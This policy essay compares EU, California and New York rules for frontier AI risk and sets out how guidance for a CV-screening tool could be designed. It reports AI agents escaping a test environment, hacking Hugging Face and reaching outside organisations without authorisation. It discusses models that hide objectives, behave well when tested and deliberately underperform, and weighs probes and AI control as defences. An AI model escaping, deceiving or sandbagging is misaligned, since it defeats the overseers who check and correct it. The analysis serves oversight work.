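The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", its term for certain large-scale harms. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists examples that include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives developers a way to comply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) covers each measure in the Code's Safety and Security chapter.

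A company that signs the chapter must write a framework that covers when it will test its models, which safeguards apply at each level of risk, and when it expects a model to pass the highest risk level reached so far. It must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of completing the framework, and review the framework at least once a year, or sooner after a serious incident or near miss.

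The levels, or risk tiers, must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond any the company's models have reached. The company also adds a safety margin, because a model may gain abilities after the assessment, testers may fail to bring out its full abilities, and people may find ways around the safeguards. Suppose a tier begins when a model can complete 60% of a set of virology tasks. If better prompting could add ten percentage points and later improvements another five, the company should treat a model that scores 45% as having reached the tier. The company may develop or release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to restrict the model, withdraw it or add safeguards, then reassess the risk.

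This is more exact than Article 9's residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable", but the company still writes the criteria. It must justify them, and the AI Office can disagree. The chapter also calls for at least state-of-the-art methods in many cases, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. That requirement becomes stricter as the best companies improve, but it is weak wherever even they do little.

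Before release, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report on the risks it found, its tests and safeguards, and any outside evaluations. The company must repeat the full assessment if its reasons for judging the risk acceptable no longer hold, for example because customers have started connecting the model to laboratory equipment.

The requirements are lighter for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. A company must normally publish summaries of its framework and Model Report when that would help reduce risk, but it doesn't have to for such a model. This makes sense for a smaller version of an existing model. But if testers missed a dangerous ability in the first model, the second may share it and get less outside scrutiny.

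The chapter also sets rules on who inside the company is responsible for these decisions. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets these rules and provides a checklist. Companies must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For the virus risk, a board committee might oversee the work, a head of research own the risk, a separate team monitor it, and internal auditors check that the process works. All four need enough staff, money, computing power and information.

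Stelling and colleagues found that few companies had such a structure on paper. Only four of the 12 frameworks mentioned a senior risk officer or a similar role, and seven scored zero on internal audit. If the head of research is both responsible for the risk and checks the work, nobody may be in a position to stop a rushed release.

### What signing brings, and how enforcement has gone

The European Commission (2025) says that developers can rely on the Code's safety chapter to comply with their duties on systemic risk. Under Article 55, however, only a harmonised standard would create a presumption of conformity. A developer that doesn't sign has the same duties and must show that it meets them in another way. Tech Policy Press reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed none of it.

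The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information or access to a model, require safeguards, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as the Commission's "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

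The AI Office used those powers quickly. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Euronews reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

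These cases also reveal a possible gap in the law. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) explains that it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. If it does not, the EU's duties would not cover the period before the developer has finished its safeguards, when a model may be most dangerous.

By late November the Commission was still gathering information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament object that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and call for the EU to build the capacity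 to check them. The requests suggest that the AI Office is unwilling to rely only on what companies volunteer, but after three months of questions it is still unsettled how good a safeguard must be.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put more weight on public disclosure. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The dates, reporting deadlines and fines for both states come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Stelling and colleagues.

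| | EU (AI Act and Code) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who sees the framework | The AI Office, with public summaries where needed | The public | The public |
| Who sets the acceptable risk | The company, subject to challenge by the AI Office | The company | The company |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | From two days, depending on severity | 15 days | 72 hours |
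| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

For a developer with annual turnover of $50 billion, the highest EU fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the fine for one violation in California. One clear advantage of SB 53 is that the frameworks it requires must cover a developer's internal use of its models, which makes it harder to argue that an unreleased model is outside the law.

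Enforcing a company's own promises can also discourage it from making specific, demanding ones. Suppose one developer promises a filter that stops 99% of attacks and achieves 97%, while another promises "appropriate" filtering and achieves 80%. The first has broken its framework and the second probably hasn't, even though the second's model is more dangerous. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and vague wording makes a violation harder to prove.

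Companies can also change their promises. Stelling and colleagues found that some revised frameworks had become weaker without a clear justification. SB 53 requires developers to publish their reasons for any material change. A company may still lower its standards, but the public can see the change and judge the company's reasons.

California had considered a stricter law, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required outside safety assessments and a built-in way to shut a model down. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that SB 53 kept the older bill's claims about catastrophic risk but dropped the means of checking them. They overstate the losses by including civil penalties, since SB 53 does impose fines. They are right that it dropped outside checks, which Illinois will require from 2028.

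### How outsiders judge the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. They also calculated that a company that copied the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54% overall, which they called the "peer ceiling".

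| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

A typical company could triple its score by adopting commitments that competitors have already made, so it can't easily claim that they are impractical. The largest gap is in governance, where companies can borrow from other industries. Even an imaginary company that combined the best existing commitments would score poorly on risk analysis, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

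The scores measure which commitments a company has put in writing, not how safe it is, and a company may do more or less than it has written. Choosing and weighting the criteria also involves judgement, and a company could reasonably object to being held to nuclear standards when its field is a few years old. The study dates from December 2025, and frameworks change fast. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

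Reviews of a single company's evidence can be more detailed, and the evaluation group METR has done several for Anthropic. One published in May (METR, 2026) examined the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". Later tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a key field persuaded METR, which would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the company's report.

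In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the risk from misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

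Why a model is judged safe matters as much to a regulator as the judgment itself. A filter that works may also keep the model's successor safe, but a finding that the model isn't capable enough to do much damage no longer applies once the company releases a more capable one, perhaps within months.

In November, after getting much more access to non-public data, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So people who have seen much of the same evidence can disagree even about whether the "if" in "if X, then Y" has been met.

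Other outsiders can't easily settle that dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That reason may well be genuine, but readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see, which is a good argument for giving a regulator the full version. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the October review, though it made no redactions to that review and METR did not change its conclusions.

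### Can testing behaviour show that a model is safe?

Seth and Sankarapu doubt that more of the usual testing would help. In these tests, evaluators give a model tasks or try to provoke it into misbehaving, and record what it does. Laws increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape control. But a model that conceals an objective during tests leaves the same record as one that never had it, so passing cannot show that a model has no hidden objective.

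Suppose there is a 5% chance before testing that a model has a hidden objective. If the tests would expose 80% of such models, a pass reduces the chance to about 1%:

0.05 × 0.2 ÷ (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 0.01

If such models always recognise a test and behave well in it, the chance after a pass is still 5%. The pass doesn't show which case applies.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that the argument has limits. Behavioural tests work well for measuring bias, so the argument does not undermine the test with altered CVs. Behavioural tests can also show that a model has a dangerous ability, since a model cannot complete a task by accident 50 times in a row. Showing that a model lacks the ability is harder, because it may be deliberately underperforming.

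Their reading of the law is less well supported. They estimate what access would be needed to produce the evidence each of 21 laws and policies requires, but they checked only four against the original text. The EU Code requires acceptable risk with a margin for error, which is a lower standard than proof that no hidden objective exists. Still, a company that calls the risk acceptable because its model has no hidden objectives needs some evidence for that, and a clean test record is weak evidence.

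Seth and Sankarapu also want evaluators to look inside models. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical test that reads a model's internal activity. In a study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a probe that checks a million answers will catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 honest ones. They would therefore combine probes with two other methods: disabling parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes, and comparing the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would repeat the work and publish the result even if it failed.

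This is feasible for some smaller models but not yet fully feasible for the largest. It could also create a new kind of false confidence, because a probe may track something that has little to do with why the model behaves as it does. Seth and Sankarapu regard this as the strongest objection to their proposal, and suggest that laws should require less if a trial cannot make the evidence reproducible.

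The most persuasive reply to their main argument is AI control, an approach that doesn't require knowing the model's goals. The developer assumes that the model may be hostile and tries to stop it from doing serious harm. The model might work in a sealed environment, with another system checking its actions and a person approving any that cannot be undone. A team then plays the part of a hostile model and tries to beat these safeguards. If the team fails repeatedly, the developer has evidence of low risk that does not depend on the model being honest in tests.

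Seth and Sankarapu respond that control limits risk only while the safeguards hold, and that laws often concern the model itself. The second point matters less, since a legislature that wants to prevent a catastrophe should accept any sound way of doing so. The first is serious because the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face had escaped from a testing environment, and a team of people may not think of everything a more capable model would try. Control also fails once someone steals the model and runs it elsewhere. A developer that relies on control should have to report every escape, including harmless ones, because escapes are the best available measure of whether the safeguards hold.

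## What should guidance for a specific use contain?

A CV-screening tool's errors are easier to count than a frontier model's, so a regulator can write guidance that an employer could follow without paying a lawyer to interpret it.

### The parts a company can act on

Guidance should start by stating the use and the people it covers, since a measure that is essential for one system may be pointless for another. Tamponi and colleagues point out that a self-driving car must withstand deliberate attacks, while an epidemiologist's model of how a virus spreads may not need to. A clear scope also lets companies see when the guidance doesn't fit their case. If a regulator has tested its advice only on English CVs for office jobs, an employer hiring welders in Poland shouldn't rely on it. The people covered should include everyone the tool scores, including the 380 applicants whose CVs nobody opened.

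A baseline list of measures saves employers from each having to work out the same answer. The list should give the developer and the deployer different tasks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, while deployers know the use but may not know the weaknesses. An employer told only to "ensure the tool is fair" will probably ask the developer for a letter saying that it is, and do no checks of its own.

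Each measure needs evidence that it was carried out, preferably evidence that is hard to produce without doing the work, such as the times a recruiter opened and closed each CV.

A numerical limit shows whether a measure has worked only if the guidance also specifies the test. Suppose the limit is a gap of five percentage points, and adding a career break to test CVs makes a screening tool remove 9% of them from the shortlist and add 2%. The true gap is seven points, so the tool should fail. With 200 pairs of CVs that differ only in the career break, it would still pass about one test in five by luck. A developer that ran three tests on different CVs and reported only the best would have about an even chance of passing. The guidance should make developers report every run. It could also ask for 800 pairs, which would cut the chance of passing a single test by luck to below 5%. Where no accepted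 measure exists, as with the quality of an explanation to a rejected applicant, the regulator would do better to publish good and bad examples than to invent a score.

Guidance should let developers use equivalent alternatives to the measures it lists, so that it doesn't lock them into today's methods. A developer may have a better bias test than the regulator's, perhaps one that varies ten features of a CV at once. To use it, the developer should have to show that it catches the same faults at least as often. Otherwise, anyone could skip the listed measures by claiming to have an alternative.

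The guidance has to list the events that trigger a new test and assign each one to whoever learns of it first, because earlier results may no longer hold for a new version or a new use.

The guidance also needs an expiry date, because a regulator that must renew its guidance will look at it again. Without an expiry date, the regulator can put off changing it for years.

### An illustration for the CV tool

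This table is an illustration. No regulator has issued it, and its numbers are placeholders that a regulator would have to justify.

| Part | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Use covered | Tools that score or rank CVs for a shortlist, in the job types and languages the developer has tested | Vacancies within those job types and languages |
| People covered | Everyone whose CV the tool scores | Everyone who applies, including people whose CVs nobody opens |
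| Bias test | Before release, score 200 pairs of CVs that differ only in a two-year career break. Repeat for signs of sex, ethnicity, age and disability | Before first use and every three months, choose 200 CVs from qualified past applicants for the developer to test in the same way |
| Limit | A shortlisting rate no more than five percentage points lower for the altered CVs | If a test exceeds the limit, stop using the scores and reopen recent rejections |
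| Human review | Flag each CV that would reach the shortlist if its career break were filled | For each vacancy, have a recruiter read the flagged CVs and 20 random ones, with authority to overrule the score |
| Notice and appeal | Explain in plain words what raises or lowers a score | Tell applicants about the tool before they apply, and review any rejection within 14 days if the applicant asks |
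| Evidence | Every test run, including failures, with the version tested | The times when the recruiter opened and closed each CV, and the outcome of each review |
| Equivalent route | Another test, if the developer shows that it detects a five-point gap at least as often | A recruiter reads every CV before seeing its score |
| Test again when | The model, training data or scoring method changes | The employer hires for a new job type, country or language, or a complaint reveals a fault |
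| Expiry | Two years after publication, with six more months for tools already in use | The same |

The bias test would very probably have caught the fault through which the woman in 140th place lost her chance. At the shortlisting rates in the earlier example, it would have shown a gap of about 30 points before the tool scored any real applicants. The employer would still have to add local duties, such as Colorado's deadline for explaining a rejection.

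### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the employer is small and gets 10 applications a week. If 15% of applicants are qualified, it would need more than two and a half years to collect 200 qualified CVs, so it cannot supply them for the "bias test" line. Instead, the developer has to pool CVs from similar employers and send each of them the result. The "human review" line also changes, because a recruiter can read all ten CVs in under an hour and doesn't need a sample. The limit stays at five points because a wrong rejection harms an applicant as much at a small firm as at a large one.

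If the tool only schedules interviews, most of the table does not apply. The European Commission's draft examples exempt such a tool, even if it lets candidates ask for a sign language interpreter or a longer interview, because it plays no part in selecting them. The "evidence" line then requires only a record of why the tool is exempt, which the law firm Hogan Lovells calls key to relying on an exemption. The "test again" line still applies, with a new trigger, because a scheduler that began offering the best slots to the highest scorers would no longer be purely logistical.

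Dropping the bias test completely would be a mistake, though. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* warns that workplace AI can also create risks under employment law. If interview slots fill in three days and booking an interpreter takes a week, a deaf applicant misses out even though no system scored her. The employer should at least compare interview waiting times for applicants who do and don't request an interpreter.

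A developer can't exempt a ranking tool by splitting it into harmless-looking modules. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), authorities would judge modules that jointly influence a decision as one system. A procedural module can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed into that decision.

Suppose an AI agent ranks the applicants and emails the rejections by itself. The "use covered" line only needs to mention agents, because the Commission's draft treats human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system's purpose is on the high-risk list. The "human review" line changes most, because the agent leaves no time for a recruiter to read a sample. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's technology regulator, recommends human approval before irreversible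 actions, such as sending communications. The agent could therefore draft the rejections but not send them until the recruiter had finished the sample, however long that took. The developer should enforce this by blocking the agent's access to email, because an agent may disregard an instruction in its prompt.

The "bias test" line has to cover the agent's whole run. Reed and colleagues note that the user sets an agent's goal, while the agent chooses the means and can change them as it works. The agent might look up one applicant on the web but not another, and a test of only the final scoring step would miss this. The "evidence" line also has to include every step, and testing every three months is no longer often enough, because an agent could reject thousands of people in an afternoon.

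### Three real examples

Three documents from the spring of 2026 show how far regulators have got:

| Part | European Commission's draft on high-risk systems | Singapore's framework for AI agents | US guidance on banks' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use and people covered | Detailed examples for each listed use | Any organisation that deploys agents | Statistical models, mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets |
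| Measures | Left to later guidance | Many, divided among teams and suppliers | General principles |
| Evidence | Documents that support an exemption | Includes override rates and review times | Validation and monitoring |
| Numerical limits | None, as it only classifies systems | Warning signs without pass marks | Left to each bank |
| Equivalent route | A developer can argue for an exemption | Open, as the framework is advice | Open, as banks need not follow it |
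| Triggers | Depends on the system's intended purpose | Each organisation defines its own | Left to each bank's monitoring |
| Expiry | Examples "may be updated over time" | A "living document" | None stated, and the last version stood for 15 years |

The European Commission's draft guidelines are easily the best on scope. An employer can find its own tool, or one close to it, among the examples. For instance, a background check that flags "unexplained employment gaps" is high-risk, while an app that helps applicants tailor their CVs is outside the hiring category. The guidelines won't be binding, but Jones Day expects authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). Their weakness is that they don't explain how to make a high-risk tool safe. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that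 guidance on that is due to follow.

Singapore's framework is the most useful on measures and evidence. It suggests tracking how often people overrule an agent and how quickly they approve its actions, since rare overrides or very fast approvals may mean that nobody is really checking. It doesn't set a threshold for either, and rare overrides could also mean that the agent performs well.

The case studies contain some of its most practical advice. Dayos, a software company, scored each type of IT request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles the safest 60% of requests alone, needs an engineer's approval for the next 30%, and may not handle the rest. A regulator could sort hiring tasks in the same way. X0PA, which sells recruitment agents, leaves shortlisting and final selection to people and trains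 them to notice when an agent misreads an unusual career path. The CV tool had a similar fault. The case study reports no error rates, so readers can't tell from it whether the training helps.

The American guidance offers an employer the least. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew 1997 guidance on one specific use, credit scoring. The general principles that now apply exclude generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and banks won't face supervisory criticism for not following them. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must work out for themselves how to handle AI agents. Still, openly excluding these systems is better than pretending that advice on credit models fits a language model, and bank regulators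 plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

### Testing guidance in a regulatory sandbox

A regulator could test its guidance in a regulatory sandbox. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, traces the idea to the UK government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, who modelled it on clinical trials. The UK's financial regulator opened the first sandbox for financial technology in 2016.

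Sandboxes mostly give each participant individual advice, but an authority could run one more like a trial. Suppose ten developers of hiring tools join. The authority randomly picks five to receive the table above and gives the others only the text of the AI Act. It then plants a fault in a copy of each tool and counts how many developers find it. If four of the five with the table find the fault and only one of the others does, the table probably helps, although luck alone would produce a result at least that favourable about one time in ten.

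A fault such as a penalty for career breaks would show whether developers can follow the table, while a penalty for part-time work, which the table doesn't mention, would show whether they look beyond it. The authority could also have two developers test the same tool. If one reports a gap of two points and the other reports nine, the instructions are too loose.

Time is short for such a trial in the EU. According to the European Parliament's timeline, member states have until 2 August 2027 to get at least one sandbox running, a year later than the Act first required. The duties for hiring tools start four months after that deadline.

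Capacity is a bigger problem. Ahern writes that sandboxes take a lot of resources and directly help only the firms inside them. An authority that admits 10 developers a year from a market of 1,000 would need a century to admit them all, but guidance based on what the first 10 learned could reach the other 990 at once. National authorities may also interpret the Act differently, and Ahern warns that developers could then shop around for the most convenient sandbox, which would presumably draw them to one that tolerated a ten-point gap.

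Participation is voluntary, and developers may not want to join, because the authority cannot relax the Act's rules and finishing the programme brings no presumption of conformity. Article 57 protects participants from fines under the Act if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith, but the developer of the CV tool may still prefer to do its own assessment in private. Developers who join will probably be more careful than average, so guidance that works for them might not work for others.

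There is little research on whether sandboxes work. Ahern cites studies that link financial sandboxes to more venture investment and reports mixed findings on competition. Neither outcome shows whether customers suffered less harm.

### Objections to detailed guidance

Companies often do what is on a checklist and then stop, as critics of checklists expect. In the earlier cost example, the developer stops spending once it has spent enough to earn protection. It could also tune its tool to ignore two-year career breaks, pass the test, and go on marking down people who took three years out.

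A regulator can make this harder by publishing the method and the limit but varying the length of the break, and by sometimes testing for a fault that isn't in the table. A completed checklist also shouldn't give legal protection to a company that knows about a fault and does nothing, such as a developer that learns its tool penalises part-time work.

Some protection will still be lost, because a company that can take care cheaply might have done more under a vague duty for fear of falling short. Whether this loss outweighs the benefit of a list depends on how many companies now do less than the list requires. The ICO's findings suggest that many do in recruitment, so a good list would protect more applicants even if no employer went beyond it.

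Guidance also goes out of date, as the American banking agencies found with their 2011 text when language models arrived. An expiry date forces a review, but regulators can miss deadlines. The European Commission was supposed to issue its high-risk guidelines by 2 February 2026 and had only a draft by 19 May. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, the delay played a key role in speeding up the amendments that postponed the high-risk duties. If guidance on CV tools lapsed with no replacement ready, employers would again have to guess what "appropriate" means. The six extra months in the table would reduce this problem for tools already in use, but the developer of a new tool would have to justify its measures individually.

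Guidance can be revised quickly. IMDA updated its framework in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, and listed the main changes at the front so that readers don't have to compare the two versions.

Many regulators lack the expertise to write such a table, and New York's enforcement agency has admitted it is not an expert in AI. But officials need more expertise to enforce a vague duty, because they have to judge every company's measures from scratch. Regulators that write guidance will need help from companies, which have an interest in easy tests and generous limits. A regulator can accept a company's idea for a test and still run the test itself. Scoring 200 pairs of CVs takes little more than a spreadsheet and access to the tool, so a small authority could start with that and leave out, for now, any measure it can't check.
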